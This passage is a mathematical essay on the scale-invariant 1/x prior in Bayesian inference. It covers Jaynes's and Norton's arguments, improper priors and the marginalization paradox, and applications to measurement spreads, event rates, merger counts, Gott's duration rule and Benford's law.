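Von Mises used the puzzle against uniform priors. The philosopher Peter Milne used it against the 1/x prior in *A Note on Scale Invariance* (1983), and van Fraassen presents Milne's objection. The 1/x prior gives the same answer for both ratios, because each is the reciprocal of the other, but it gives a different answer for each fraction. If b is the fraction of water, the ratio of wine to water is (1 − b)/b. This involves subtraction as well as division, and the 1/x prior does not keep its form under subtraction.

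The objection succeeds against anyone who would use the 1/x prior for every positive quantity, but it is weaker against Jaynes. Changing from cubic centimetres to pints alters neither the fractions nor the ratios, so ignorance of units gives no reason to use the 1/x prior for any of the four, and none of them is a scale parameter here. Jaynes would still need some other transformation to solve the puzzle.

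One candidate is to swap the words "wine" and "water". Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, regards this as a perfect symmetry because the description of the possibilities is the same after the swap. If f is the density of the ratio r, the swap requires that f(1/r)/r = r f(r). This rules out a uniform density for r but allows many others, including a 1/x prior on the ratio and the density implied by a uniform prior on the fraction of water. Both priors give a probability of 0.5 for at least half water, as the symmetry requires, but for at least three-quarters water the 1/x prior gives about 0.25 and the uniform prior about 0.19.

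Jaynes admitted in 1973 that he didn't know how to apply his method to the wine and water problem. He suggested that it leaves so many things unspecified that no solution can have all the required invariances. Norton points out that the corresponding chapter of Jaynes's final book, published in 2003, omits this admission, although Jaynes had not found a solution.

Norton shows how easily such a conflict can arise. Suppose you know only that x lies between 0 and 1. You know just as little about 1 − x and about 1 − √(2x − x²), which also lies between 0 and 1. Applying either relabelling twice brings you back to x. The first turns the interval from 0 to 0.2 into 0.8 to 1, so these two intervals must have the same probability. The second turns it into 0.4 to 1, which must have that probability too. Values between 0.4 and 0.8 therefore have zero probability. Starting from other intervals gives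 the same result elsewhere, until no part of the range has any probability.

More ignorance therefore means the prior must satisfy more invariances, and eventually no probability distribution can satisfy them all, so someone has to decide which ones matter. For a rate, invariance under a change in the unit of time is a sensible choice, and physicists may have good reasons for it. But as van Fraassen argues, any model of a problem already assumes which parameters are relevant. Symmetry can sometimes determine the prior once someone has made those assumptions.

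### Do the two observers know the same things?

Norton also objects to the step in the clock example that makes f and g the same function. The observers know how their units are related. If observer A measures in minutes and observer B in seconds, both know that A's figure for any duration will be a sixtieth of B's. Swapping A and B would make this false, so Norton denies that they are in the same state of knowledge. He accepts that Jaynes could plausibly treat the difference as unimportant, but this is a weaker basis than perfect symmetry.

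Norton is right about the logic, but the difference does seem unimportant, because neither man can learn how often the events occur from knowing that a minute is sixty seconds.

A method that Norton accepts can also repair the argument. He considers relabellings secure only if they are their own inverses, which a shift such as x → x + 1 is not. He allows the shift anyway, because two reflections produce it, and each reflection is its own inverse. Two reciprocals can produce a change of scale in the same way. The first replaces the number of events per second with the number of seconds per event. The second divides 60 by that number to give events per minute. If someone's prior keeps the same form at both steps, it must be unchanged by multiplying the rate by 60. This requires more ignorance than Jaynes assumed, because the person must know as little about the time between events as about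 the rate.

A more practical difficulty is that people are familiar with seconds and minutes. An observer who plans to count events with an ordinary watch presumably doesn't expect a billion of them per second, since he would otherwise have chosen different equipment.

### Ignorance over a finite range

Jaynes knew that nobody is completely ignorant of scale, but he thought that rejecting the idea of complete ignorance for this reason would be like rejecting Euclidean geometry because physical points don't exist. A change from the size of an atom to the size of the galaxy would make any practical problem look different, so the symmetry holds only over a finite range in practice. He argued that the prior must still have the form 1/x within that range.

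This is a good reply if the range is wide. Suppose you know a length is between a millimetre and a kilometre. Values around 1 metre and 10 metres are both far from the limits, so it is reasonable to give the same weight to an interval near 1 metre and the corresponding interval near 10 metres. If the range is only 1 to 9, as for the cubic centimetres of water in the glass, a tenfold change of scale moves every value outside it. The limits are then a large part of what you know about the scale, and it is much less clear that the 1/x prior should apply between them.

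Jaynes preferred to call the 1/x density a "pre-prior", a starting point for building a prior. It does not itself represent any realistic state of knowledge. The principle of maximum entropy then selects the most spread-out distribution that agrees with what you know. For a continuous quantity, how spread out a distribution is depends on the density you compare it with, and the pre-prior provides that density.

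If you know only the smallest and largest possible values of x, the method gives the 1/x prior between those cut-offs. If you also know the average, it gives a density proportional to e^(−kx)/x between them, with k chosen to match that average. A pre-prior can therefore be useful without describing anyone's beliefs. But the choice of pre-prior still matters, since starting from a uniform density would give a uniform prior between the same cut-offs.

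### Is a prior ever free of information?

A person who adopts the 1/x prior between 1 and 1000 believes that x is twice as likely to be above 10 as below it. This is a definite opinion, and they could lose money by betting on it.

Norton argues that no probability distribution can represent complete ignorance. If you know nothing about x, you have no more reason to believe that it lies between 1 and 100 than between 1 and 10. Yet any prior that gives some probability to the interval from 10 to 100 makes the wider range more probable. Norton instead assigns the same degree of belief, which need not be a number, to every claim that logic neither proves nor rules out.

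One of Norton's arguments uses a secret message and two code books. The same code means "sea" in one book and "not sea" in the other. Someone completely ignorant of the truth would have the same degree of belief in the message whichever book was in use, so every claim must get the same degree of belief as its negation. Norton then shows that all uncertain claims must have the same degree of belief, using the rule that a claim can't have less support than another claim that implies it.

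This is a convincing account of what "complete ignorance" means, if you take the words literally. It does little to help someone decide whether to swap envelopes, because you can't calculate an expected value without numerical probabilities. The 1/x prior provides them, but only by assuming something about the amounts.

Jeffreys himself later took a more relaxed view. In 1931 he wrote that anyone who assigned a different probability on the same data was "simply wrong". According to Kass and Wasserman, he later came to see priors as conventions that scientists could settle by international agreement, as they do units of measurement. They call such priors "reference priors". When Savage remarked that nobody had precisely defined the expression "know nothing", Jeffreys replied, "but who needs a definition?" A convention makes results easier to compare, but it gives a player no reason to stake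 money on a particular prior.

### Does "no scale was mentioned" mean ignorance of scale?

The two-envelope problem does not specify the size of the amounts, so under the principle from *The Well-Posed Problem*, its solution should not depend on their scale. This seems to support the 1/x prior. But Jaynes added that if a problem leaves out a circumstance that, by common sense, could affect the result, we have failed to state the full problem.

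Common sense suggests several such circumstances. The person who wrote the checks has a limited bank balance. Neither check can be for less than a cent, and few people could cover one for ten million dollars. These limits still leave a range of nine factors of ten, but the amounts within it are not all equally familiar. A player who finds $20 might easily believe that the other envelope holds $40, but one who finds $2 million has good reason to doubt that it holds $4 million.

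Multiplying the amounts by 100,000 makes the problem look different to her, so by Jaynes's definition she is not ignorant of the scale. She knows quite a lot about money, even though the puzzle leaves out the scale.

A player who finds a check in an unfamiliar currency is closer to ignorance. She can read the number but has no idea whether one unit would buy a house or a grain of rice. The 1/x prior between widely separated cut-offs may be reasonable for her.

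If she is ignorant of scale, then finding 100 units and finding 1,000 units are equivalent problems, at least well inside the cut-offs. Her chance of holding the smaller amount must be the same in both cases, and the expected amount in the other envelope must be the same multiple of her own. But she can't work out the multiple from this equivalence alone, because every power prior x^-s gives a constant multiple whose value depends on s. To find the multiple for the 1/x prior, she has to calculate with densities.

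## Calculating with a prior that has no finite total

Calculating an expected value means dividing by the total weight, and the 1/x prior has no finite total. The weight between 1 and L is ln L, which grows without limit as L increases, and the weight between 1/L and 1 is also ln L. The total is therefore infinite unless both the largest and the smallest values are left out. The weight grows very slowly, though, and is only about 184 between 1 and 10^80.

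### The prior between two cut-offs

To get a proper prior, keep x between two cut-offs, L0 and L1, and divide 1/x by the weight between them:

density of x = 1/(x ln(L1/L0)).

The median is halfway between the cut-offs on a logarithmic scale, at √(L0·L1). The mean is the integral of x times the density from L0 to L1. The x cancels the 1/x in the density and leaves a constant, so the integral is (L1 − L0)/ln(L1/L0).

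With L0 = 1 and L1 = 100, the median is 10 and the mean is 99/ln 100, or about 21.5. Raising L1 widens the gap between them.

| L1 (with L0 = 1) | Median | Mean | Probability that x exceeds the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 21.5 | 33% |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 72,400 | 19% |
| 1 trillion | 1 million | 36 billion | 12% |

When the upper cut-off L1 is a million, x has only a 5% chance of exceeding 500,000, but the values above 500,000 contribute half of the mean. The mean therefore depends mostly on the choice of cut-off.

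Lowering L0 reduces the mean. With L1 fixed at 100, the mean falls from 21.5 to 7.2 as L0 goes from 1 to 0.0001, and it approaches zero as L0 does. If both cut-offs move, the mean can go to infinity, to zero or to anything in between, depending on how fast each one moves. The full 1/x prior therefore has no definite expected value.

Some probabilities also depend on the cut-offs. With cut-offs at 1/1,000 and 1,000, the probability that x is below 1 is 1/2. With cut-offs at 1/1,000,000 and 1,000, it is 2/3. The ratio of the probabilities of two fixed intervals doesn't depend on the cut-offs, as long as both intervals lie inside them.

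### Letting the cut-offs go

Vázquez recommends doing the calculation with a normalised prior and only then taking the limit. His work on the envelope game shows why taking a limit isn't enough. If x is uniform up to L, your envelope holds more than L with probability 1/4, however large L is, so a safe procedure also needs a check for this.

1. Choose L0 and L1, and calculate with the proper prior between them.
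2. Move L0 towards zero and L1 towards infinity, at different relative speeds, and see whether the answer settles on the same value.
3. Check that the region near the cut-offs contributes less and less to the quantity you asked about, until its contribution vanishes.

The last step mentions the quantity because probabilities can converge when expectations do not. Suppose a component fails after one hour, and you want to know the average lifetime τ of such components. If lifetimes follow an exponential distribution, the likelihood is (1/τ)e^(−1/τ), and the 1/τ prior gives a posterior proportional to e^(−1/τ)/τ². This posterior has a finite total and a median of 1.44 hours. Its mean is about 6.3 hours with an upper cut-off of 1,000 hours and 13.2 hours with a cut-off of a million, and it keeps growing without limit as the cut-off rises. The probability that τ exceeds 1,000 hours is only about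 0.1%, but values that large keep raising the mean. If a second component also lasts an hour, the posterior falls off faster and its mean is 2 hours.

Nearly identical distributions can also have finite expectations that disagree. Kass and Wasserman give an example in which you measure each of n quantities once, with a normal error of standard deviation 1, and want the sum of the quantities' squares. With n = 100, the expected value is the sum of the squared readings plus 100 under uniform priors, but usually about that sum minus 100 under very broad but proper normal priors. The two posteriors assign similar probabilities, and measurement error does not explain the gap of 200.

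### When the data make the posterior proper

A posterior is proper if the prior times the likelihood has a finite total. A 1/x prior has infinite weight at both ends of the range, so the likelihood has to fall towards zero quickly enough at each end to make the total finite.

Suppose you count events for an hour in a Poisson process with rate λ. If you see n events, the likelihood is proportional to λ^n e^(−λ). The factor e^(−λ) keeps the posterior's weight finite at large rates, and λ^n keeps it finite near zero, but only if n is at least 1. If you see no events, the posterior is e^(−λ)/λ, which still has infinite weight near zero.

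A lower cut-off hides this problem without solving it. The table gives the probability that λ is below 0.01 per hour, starting from the 1/λ prior.

| Lower cut-off | Probability after no events | Probability after one event |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 36% | 0.9% |
| 0.000001 | 69% | 1.0% |
| 10^-12 | 85% | 1.0% |

After one event, the answer settles at about 1%. After none, it creeps up towards certainty, so the cut-off determines the answer.

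Robert and colleagues accept improper priors but reject inference from a posterior like this one, arguing that it is not a probability distribution and lacks a mathematical theory. Taraldsen, Tufto and Lindqvist (2018), in *Statistics with improper posteriors*, argue that e^(−λ)/λ is nevertheless the correct way to record an hour without events. This posterior does contain information, because rates from 1 to 10 had the same weight as rates from 0.001 to 0.01 before the observation and have about a tenth as much afterwards. In *Improper posteriors are not improper* (2017), the same three had already pointed out that you can use this posterior as the prior for further observations. If one event occurs in the second hour, the result is proportional to e^(−2λ), which is proper and agrees with a single calculation for one event in two hours.

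This is a good reason to keep the function e^(−λ)/λ in your notes. But to decide after the first hour whether to insure against the event, you would still need a lower limit on the rate from somewhere else.

### The spread between groups

The same difficulty arises in hierarchical models, which statisticians use to analyse several related groups together. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, uses the example of coaching programmes for the Scholastic Aptitude Test at eight schools. In the model, the true effects of coaching follow a normal distribution across schools, and the problem is to estimate its standard deviation.

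A 1/σ prior usually works for the spread of measurement errors. An instrument that makes no errors can't give two different readings of the same quantity, so the likelihood falls to zero as σ does. The prior fails for the spread of true effects across schools, because nobody observes those effects directly. The differences between the observed effects could all be sampling error, so the likelihood stays above zero even when the true effects don't vary at all. The posterior therefore has infinite weight near zero, as the prior does.

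Gelman warns that if the prior is cut off below some value L0, the posterior depends strongly on the choice of L0. Suppose, for simplicity, that the data rule out spreads above 10 points and are equally likely under all smaller ones. The posterior is then the 1/x prior restricted to values between L0 and 10, and its median is √(10·L0). The median is 1 point if L0 is 0.1, and 0.1 points if L0 is 0.001.

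A common substitute for the 1/x prior is an inverse-gamma distribution for the variance, with both parameters set to a small number such as 0.001. This prior is proper, but it approaches the 1/x prior as that number goes to zero, and the posterior again becomes sensitive to the number chosen. In the eight-schools example, Gelman found that this prior strongly constrained the result. He suggested a uniform prior on the standard deviation, which has finite weight near zero and gives a proper posterior if there are at least three groups. For a small number of groups he preferred a half-t distribution, the positive half of a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails.

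The advice has since changed. A post on Gelman's blog, *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* (2018), reports a move away from uniform and inverse-gamma priors and, after trials of several others, a preference for the positive half of a normal distribution with scale 1. This prior is sensible if a spread of about 1 is plausible in the units used, so choosing it requires some knowledge of scale. Another option is a uniform prior on the share of the total variance that comes from sampling error. This gives a proper posterior, but *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021) argues against it because it assumes the two sources of variance are of the same order of magnitude.

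An improper posterior doesn't always matter in practice. Kass and Wasserman distinguish between small samples, where no choice of a broad proper prior gives a stable answer, and large ones, where the data clearly indicate a positive spread. Suppose the likelihood at zero is a millionth of its peak value, and the peak is about one unit wide on a natural-log scale. The region near zero would then hold 1% of the posterior only if the prior's lower cut-off were about 10^4343 times smaller than the spread at the peak. Any cut-off a person would actually choose therefore gives practically the same answer, even though the weight near zero is infinite without one.

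### The marginalization paradox

Even a proper posterior can be misleading if it comes from an improper prior. In 1972 the statisticians Stone and Dawid published an example in which two ways of calculating the same posterior give different results. The next year, they and Zidek published a range of similar examples and called the conflict the marginalization paradox, because both ways involve marginalizing, or averaging over quantities other than the one being estimated.

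The 1972 example uses two exponentially distributed quantities, such as the lifetimes of two components, A and B. Suppose that the average lifetime of B's type is θ times that of A's, and that θ is equally likely to be 1 or 4. Someone times both components on a clock of unknown speed and gets readings of a ticks for A and b ticks for B. If B's failure rate is φ per tick, A's is θφ, and with exponential lifetimes the density of the two readings is

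θφ² e^(−φ(θa + b)).

Ann sees both readings. She knows nothing about the clock, so she gives φ a uniform prior and averages over it. The resulting likelihood for θ is proportional to θ/(θ + r)³, where r is the ratio b/a. Ben sees only r. Its density is θ/(θ + r)², which doesn't involve φ, so he needs no prior for the clock.

Suppose the readings are equal, so r = 1. Ann's likelihoods for θ = 1 and θ = 4 are in the ratio 1/8 to 4/125, so she gives θ = 1 a probability of 80%. Ben's are 1/4 and 4/25, so he gives it 61%. Ann would get 80% for any two equal readings, whether they were 3 ticks or 3 million. The number of ticks seems irrelevant to her answer, so it is hard to see why Ben, who doesn't know it, should get a different one. This kind of disagreement is impossible with proper priors.

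Ben is right. If you repeatedly chose θ by tossing a coin and then simulated the lifetimes, θ would equal 1 in about 61% of the cases where the ratio was close to 1, whatever the speed of the clock. Stone, Dawid and Zidek, in *Paradox, simple inconsistency, or serious pathology*, offer to accept a long series of increasingly large bets from anyone who uses Ann's probabilities.

Ann's mistake was to use a uniform prior for φ. With a 1/φ prior, the exponent in her likelihood falls from 3 to 2, and she agrees with Ben. The 1/x prior removes the paradox in this example. Some more complicated problems also have a prior that removes it, but Dawid, Stone and Zidek found such priors unsatisfactory for other reasons.

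### Jaynes's reply and two kinds of limit

Jaynes thought the paradox had seriously damaged scientific inference, and he argued about it for years with the statisticians who published it. He objected that they reasoned intuitively about infinite quantities when they should have taken limits of finite ones. He thought a careful analysis would show that Ann and Ben had different prior information, and so had no reason to agree.

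Stone and colleagues also accept that an improper prior should be a limit of proper ones. They replace Ann's uniform prior with the proper density k e^(−kφ), which is nearly flat over a wide range when k is small. Her likelihood for θ becomes proportional to θ/(1 + w(θ + r))³, where w = a/k. If the readings are held fixed and k goes to zero, w grows without bound and Ann's probability approaches 80%.

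But the readings Ann should expect also depend on k. Under her prior, φ is typically around 1/k, so a typical reading is around k ticks and w stays moderate however small k is. For two equal readings, her probability that θ = 1 is 33% if w is 0.1, 67% if w is 1 and 78% if w is 10. Averaged over the readings her prior predicts when r = 1, her probability is exactly Ben's 61%. She would reach the upper extreme of 80% only with readings that her prior made very improbable.

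Wallstrom (2007), in *The Marginalization Paradox and the Formal Bayes' Law*, concludes that the dispute depends on which kind of limit you use. Jeffreys and Jaynes used pointwise limits, which hold the data fixed while the cut-offs move. Stone's probability limits require the error to go to zero on average over the data that each proper prior predicts. Wallstrom shows that the paradox can't arise if you accept only probability limits. In an earlier paper, *The marginalization paradox does not imply inconsistency for improper priors*, he traced Ann's error to cancelling an infinite factor from the numerator and denominator of a fraction. He thought Jaynes was fundamentally right to blame careless handling of infinities, but less successful in blaming a difference in prior information.

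For changes of scale, probability limits exist and agree with the posteriors you get by multiplying 1/x by the likelihood. Wallstrom thinks this explains why the 1/x prior works well in simple problems. Such limits seem to be rare in problems with many related unknowns, so he still regards the paradox as a serious challenge to Jaynes's programme.

### Halving, doubling and the cut-offs

*Inconsistency between Frequentist and Bayesian inference, approximation of improper priors* (Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié, 2026) discusses a puzzle by Fraser, Monette and Ng that makes the difference between the limits easy to see. Someone picks a positive whole number m. A machine then prints half of m (rounded down, but never below 1), 2m or 2m + 1, each with probability 1/3. The printed number n is therefore larger than m with probability 2/3, whatever m is.

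Now suppose you see n and give every whole number the same prior weight. The possible values of m are n/2 (rounded down), 2n and 2n + 1, all equally probable. For any n above 1, you conclude that the probability that n is larger than m is only 1/3.

Adding a cut-off accounts for the missing probability. If m is uniform from 1 to N, any printed number n above N/2 must have come from doubling, because halving would require m = 2n, which is above the cut-off. The machine prints such a number about half the time, however large N is, and then n is certainly larger than m. In the other half, the probability that n is larger than m is about 1/3, so the average is 2/3. As N grows, the cut-off eventually becomes irrelevant for any fixed n, but it still affects the average over the numbers the machine prints.

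If you weight each m by 1/m instead, the probability of a printed number above N/2 is about 12% when N is 1,000 and 6% when N is a million, and it keeps falling as N grows. When n is large but well below the cut-off, the posterior probability that it exceeds m is close to 2/3, as it should be. The 1/m prior gives about the same total weight to each binary length of m, whereas the uniform prior doubled the weight with each additional digit.

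Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié prove that when the two sets of probabilities are separated by a fixed gap, as they are under the uniform prior here, no sequence of proper priors can make the average error vanish. They also refute a conjecture by Berger and colleagues that the choice of cut-offs doesn't affect this kind of convergence. Their counterexample amounts to adding a uniform prior to the 1/x prior and taking one reading with a multiplicative error. The average error vanishes if the lower cut-off approaches zero much faster than the upper one grows, but not if the cut-offs are 1/L and L. The safe procedure should therefore vary how fast the two cut-offs move relative to each other.

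### Probability theories with infinite totals

*Conditional probability and improper priors* (2020) strongly rejects the view that improper priors are merely limits of proper ones, although it accepts that they can arise as limits. The alternative is to build a theory of probability that allows infinite totals from the start.

In 1955, Alfréd Rényi proposed a theory of probability that takes conditional probability as its basic concept. The probability of an event A given B is the weight of the outcomes in both, divided by the weight of B, where B can be any event with a finite positive weight. Under the 1/x prior, the probability that x is between 1 and 10, given that it is between 1 and 1,000, is 1/3. Without such a condition, the probability that x is between 1 and 10 has no value. In this theory, the 1/x prior represents the collection of distributions obtained by restricting it to ranges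 with finite weight.

Lindley based his 1965 textbook on Rényi's theory but retracted it after seeing the marginalization paradoxes, writing that "impropriety must go". Taraldsen and colleagues think his original approach was right. They extend Rényi's theory to allow improper posteriors, and they reject the step from Ann's answer to Ben's. With a proper prior, if Ann's posterior depends on the readings only through their ratio, it must also be the posterior given the ratio alone. That rule can fail when the total weight is infinite, so the theory contains no contradiction.

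*On the proper treatment of improper distributions* (2017) is more conservative. It keeps the standard axioms of probability except the requirement that the total be one, and it allows conditioning only on data that give a proper posterior. This excludes the Poisson count, because a count of zero has infinite weight under the 1/λ prior. *Improper priors and improper posteriors* (Taraldsen, Tufto and Lindqvist, 2022) develops the broader theory, which also allows improper posteriors.

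These theories give improper distributions a consistent meaning, but they don't make Ann's 80% a good basis for betting. They also don't give a single probability that the Poisson rate is below 0.01 after an hour without events. In Rényi's theory, that probability is still 36% given that the rate is above 0.001, and 69% given that it is above 0.000001.

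## Estimating spreads, rates, durations and first digits

An engineer who measures a length five times may know neither the true length nor how much the readings scatter around it. If the readings differ, a 1/x prior on the scatter gives a proper posterior and leads to a standard formula that most users learn without any mention of priors.

### The spread of a few measurements

Suppose the readings are 9.8, 9.9, 10.1, 10.3 and 10.4 mm, with normally distributed errors. Their mean, x̄, is 10.1, and the sum of their squared deviations from it, S, is 0.26. For n readings, the likelihood of a true length μ and a spread σ is proportional to

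σ^-n × exp(−A/(2σ²)), where A = S + n(μ − x̄)².

A uniform prior on μ and a 1/σ prior on the spread change the first factor to σ^-(n+1). To learn about μ alone, integrate over σ. Substituting σ = v√A removes A from the exponential and leaves A^(-n/2) times an integral that doesn't involve μ. Dividing A by S, which is a constant, gives a posterior for μ proportional to

(1 + t²/(n − 1))^(-n/2), where t = (μ − x̄)/(s/√n)

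and s² = S/(n − 1) is the usual sample variance. This is Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. W. S. Gosset, a chemist at the Guinness brewery who published as "Student", introduced it in 1908 to deal with small samples.

Here s/√n is 0.114 mm, and 95% of the t distribution with four degrees of freedom lies within 2.776 of zero, so the interval is 10.1 ± 0.32 mm. Treating s as the exact spread would give ± 0.22 mm, which is too narrow because five readings leave σ quite uncertain. Under the 1/σ prior, the 95% interval for σ runs from 0.15 to 0.73 mm.

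The same integral works for other power priors on σ, with a different exponent. The last column of the table shows how often such intervals would contain the true length if the engineer repeated the five measurements many times.

| Prior on σ | 95% posterior interval for the length (mm) | How often such intervals contain the true length |
|---|---|---|
| uniform | 9.68 to 10.52 | 97.9% |
| 1/σ | 9.78 to 10.42 | 95% |
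| 1/σ² | 9.84 to 10.36 | 91.7% |

Of the three priors, only 1/σ makes the two percentages agree. That is a good practical reason to use it, even for someone who doubts that any prior can represent ignorance. With thirty readings, the choice would matter much less, because either alternative would change the width of the interval by only about 2%.

### The rate of rare events

For a Poisson process with rate λ, the likelihood of n events in a time t is proportional to λ^n e^(−λt). Multiplying by 1/λ gives

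λ^(n−1) e^(−λt),

which is a gamma distribution with mean n/t and standard deviation √n/t. If a machine breaks down four times in two years, the posterior mean is two breakdowns a year, the same as the observed frequency. The 95% interval is wide, from 0.54 to 4.4 a year.

A uniform prior on the rate would give a mean of 2.5 breakdowns a year, while a uniform prior on the average time between breakdowns would give 1.5 from the same record. The 1/x prior gives 2 whether it is applied to the rate or the time, because it keeps its form when one is converted to the other.

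More generally, a prior of λ^-s gives a mean of (n + 1 − s)/t. Changing the prior from 1/λ to 1/√λ, which Jeffreys's general rule gives for counts, has the same effect as adding half an event to the record, and changing it to a uniform prior adds a whole event. Since the uncertainty is about √n events, half an event is half a standard deviation when n is 1, but a twentieth of a standard deviation when n is 100.

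### Counting neutron-star mergers

Astronomers have to make this choice when they estimate how often pairs of neutron stars merge. Gravitational-wave detectors such as LIGO have recorded hundreds of mergers, mostly between black holes, but only two that were clearly between two neutron stars. In *Implications of low neutron star merger rates for gamma-ray bursts*, Fishbach, Ji and colleagues (2026) divided neutron-star pairs into groups by mass, so that each group contained at most one detected merger. For groups with a detection, they used the prior 1/R for the merger rate R.

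For the group containing the first detected merger, the estimated rate had a median of 53 per cubic gigaparsec per year and a 90% range of 4 to 229. (A gigaparsec is about 3.3 billion light-years.) These figures match the exponential distribution that a 1/R prior gives after one event, so we can easily calculate what the other priors would have given.

| Prior on the rate R | Median | 90% range |
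|---|---|---|
| 1/R | 53 | 4 to 229 |
| 1/√R | 90 | 13 to 299 |
| uniform | 128 | 27 to 363 |

The median more than doubles between the first row and the last. This matters because Fishbach and colleagues report that the merger rate seems too low to explain the number of short gamma-ray bursts, flashes that such mergers are thought to cause. They estimate that the bursts are 3.6 to 18 times as frequent as mergers would be at a rate of 100. Uniform priors throughout would roughly double their total merger rate, which would narrow the gap but not close it.

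In groups without a detection, the 1/R prior would give an improper posterior, so Fishbach and colleagues switched to 1/√R. The 90% upper limit is then 1.35 expected events. They describe this as conservative, although a uniform prior would give a higher limit, 2.30. A prior that depends on whether an event was detected can't describe what anyone believed beforehand. Using 1/√R for every group would avoid this, but would raise the 53 to 90.

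Counting one doubtful detection can change an estimated rate more than the choice of prior does. *GW231109_235456* (2025) examines a faint signal that may have come from a third neutron-star merger. With the 1/√R prior, the estimated rate is 106 if the faint signal and one of the two clear mergers count, and 154 if all three do. The 1/R prior would reduce these figures to about 82 and 130, so adding the third event changes the estimate about twice as much as changing the prior.

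The choice of prior hardly matters for black hole mergers. The catalogue paper *GWTC-4.0* (2025) uses the 1/√x prior for them and gives a range of 13.1 to 17.3 mergers per cubic gigaparsec per year. With well over a hundred detections, half an event more or less would shift this by under half a percent. The paper uses a uniform prior for mergers involving neutron stars because so few have been detected, and the choice matters most when detections are few.

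Astronomers haven't settled on one convention. *Joint population and strong-lensing inference for resolved gravitational-wave events* (2026) calls the 1/x prior "standard" for the rate of black-hole mergers. *Targeting black holes from metal-poor progenitors with next-generation gravitational-wave detectors* (2026) instead uses 1/√λ for event counts, which it calls the Jeffreys prior.

### The size of a town from one tramcar

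Jeffreys discussed a problem in which a total must be estimated from a single observation. In his words, which O'Reilly's *3.7 The tramcar problem* reproduces, a traveller changing trains walks into a town and "has no idea of its size". The first thing he sees is a tramcar numbered 100. If the trams are numbered consecutively from 1, how many does the town have?

Suppose someone sees tram number 100 in a town with N trams, numbered from 1, and was equally likely to see any of them. The likelihood of seeing number 100 is then 1/N if N is at least 100, and zero otherwise. With a 1/N prior, the posterior is proportional to 1/N² from 100 upwards, and the probability that the town has more than N0 trams is about 100/N0. The median is therefore just under 200, and there is a 10% chance of more than 1,000.

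Robert and colleagues point out that the maximum-likelihood estimate of N is 100, which can never be too high and is almost always too low. A uniform prior doesn't help, because the posterior is then proportional to 1/N and sums to infinity. A 1/N² prior would give a median of about 141. The estimate is proportional to the observed tram number, but the factor of two comes from the 1/N prior.

The median barely depends on an upper cut-off. If no town could have more than 10,000 trams, the median would fall from 199 to 197. The mean would be about 465 with that cut-off, about 921 with a cut-off of a million, and infinite with no cut-off.

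More observations soon reduce the influence of the prior. *A Bayesian treatment of the German tank problem* (Simon, 2023) discusses estimating the number of tanks, N, from several serial numbers. If the highest of k serial numbers is m, and m is large, the posterior median of N is about m × 2^(1/k) under the 1/N prior and m × 2^(1/(k−1)) under a uniform prior. For five serial numbers with a maximum of 100, these medians are about 115 and 119.

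### How long will it last?

The same calculation applies to time. Suppose something has lasted for a time t, and you have come across it at a random moment in its total duration T. The likelihood of t is 1/T for any T above t. With a 1/T prior the posterior density is t/T², so

P(T > Z) = t/Z for any Z above t.

The median total is 2t, which means an even chance that the thing will last at least as long again. The mean is infinite.

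The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached this rule in 1993 without mentioning a prior. He had visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. If his visit came at a random moment in the Wall's existence, there was a 50% chance that it fell in the middle half, when between a quarter and three quarters of that time had passed. In that case, the Wall would stand for another 2⅔ to 24 years. It came down 20 years after his visit. Gott applied the same argument to the human species, which he took to be 200,000 years old, and gave a 95% chance that it would last at least another 5,100 years but no more than another 7.8 million years.

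The first part of the argument is sound. However long walls last, half of all visits at random moments will fall in the middle half of a wall's existence. But Gott applied this 50% figure after learning that the Wall was eight years old, when it is a posterior probability. For P(T > Z) to equal t/Z at every age t, the prior must be proportional to 1/T. Fisher's objection to Jeffreys over the third measurement applies here too, because a probability that is correct on average over all ages need not be correct at any particular age.

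A dog picked at a random moment in its life has an even chance of being in the first half, so Gott's rule works on average. But it greatly underestimates how much longer a puppy will live, and for old dogs the estimate is much too high. The physicist Carlton Caves, who published a detailed criticism of the rule in 2000, challenged Gott to bet on whether particular dogs over ten years old would live to twice their age, which dogs that old rarely do.

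Gott could reply that his rule is meant for cases where nobody has such knowledge. That is a fair defence, but it makes the rule only as reliable as the claim of ignorance. A visitor to Berlin in 1969 knew something about politics and the durability of concrete, though perhaps not enough to improve much on the rule.

A visitor who arrives at a random date is more likely to find a long-lived wall standing than a short-lived one. The 1/T prior therefore has to describe the walls that visitors find standing. The corresponding density among all walls ever built would be 1/T², because the chance of finding a wall is proportional to how long it lasts. If the 1/T prior described all walls instead, that factor of T would cancel the 1/T likelihood of the wall's observed age, and the posterior would be proportional to 1/T, which has no finite total. Ignorance of T doesn't settle which group of walls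 the prior should describe.

### First digits

If x follows the 1/x prior between 1 and 10, the weight on values that start with the digit d is ln((d + 1)/d). Dividing by the total weight, ln 10, gives

P(first digit is d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d).

The other factors of ten give the same result, so the formula holds for the 1/x prior over any whole number of them. It is known as Benford's law, after the physicist Frank Benford, who tested it on many tables of data in 1938. About 30% of numbers should start with 1, and fewer than 5% with 9.

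O'Reilly's *3.8 The first digit problem; invariant priors*, a section of a textbook on Bayesian statistics, lists the areas of 40 European countries from a 1988 almanac as a test. The table below shows how many areas begin with each digit in the original square kilometres and in square miles.

| First digit | Benford's law | Expected out of 40 | Square kilometres | Square miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
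| 1 | 30.1% | 12.0 | 10 | 14 |
| 2 | 17.6% | 7.0 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 5.0 | 6 | 7 |
| 4 | 9.7% | 3.9 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 7.9% | 3.2 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 6.7% | 2.7 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 5.8% | 2.3 | 2 | 0 |
| 8 | 5.1% | 2.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 4.6% | 1.8 | 3 | 5 |

Forty countries are too few for a strict test, but small first digits are clearly the most common in both units, even though converting the units changes the first digit for most countries. The digits 1 to 3 start 23 of the areas in square kilometres and 26 in square miles. Benford's law predicts 24, and the expected number would be 13 if all nine digits were equally common.

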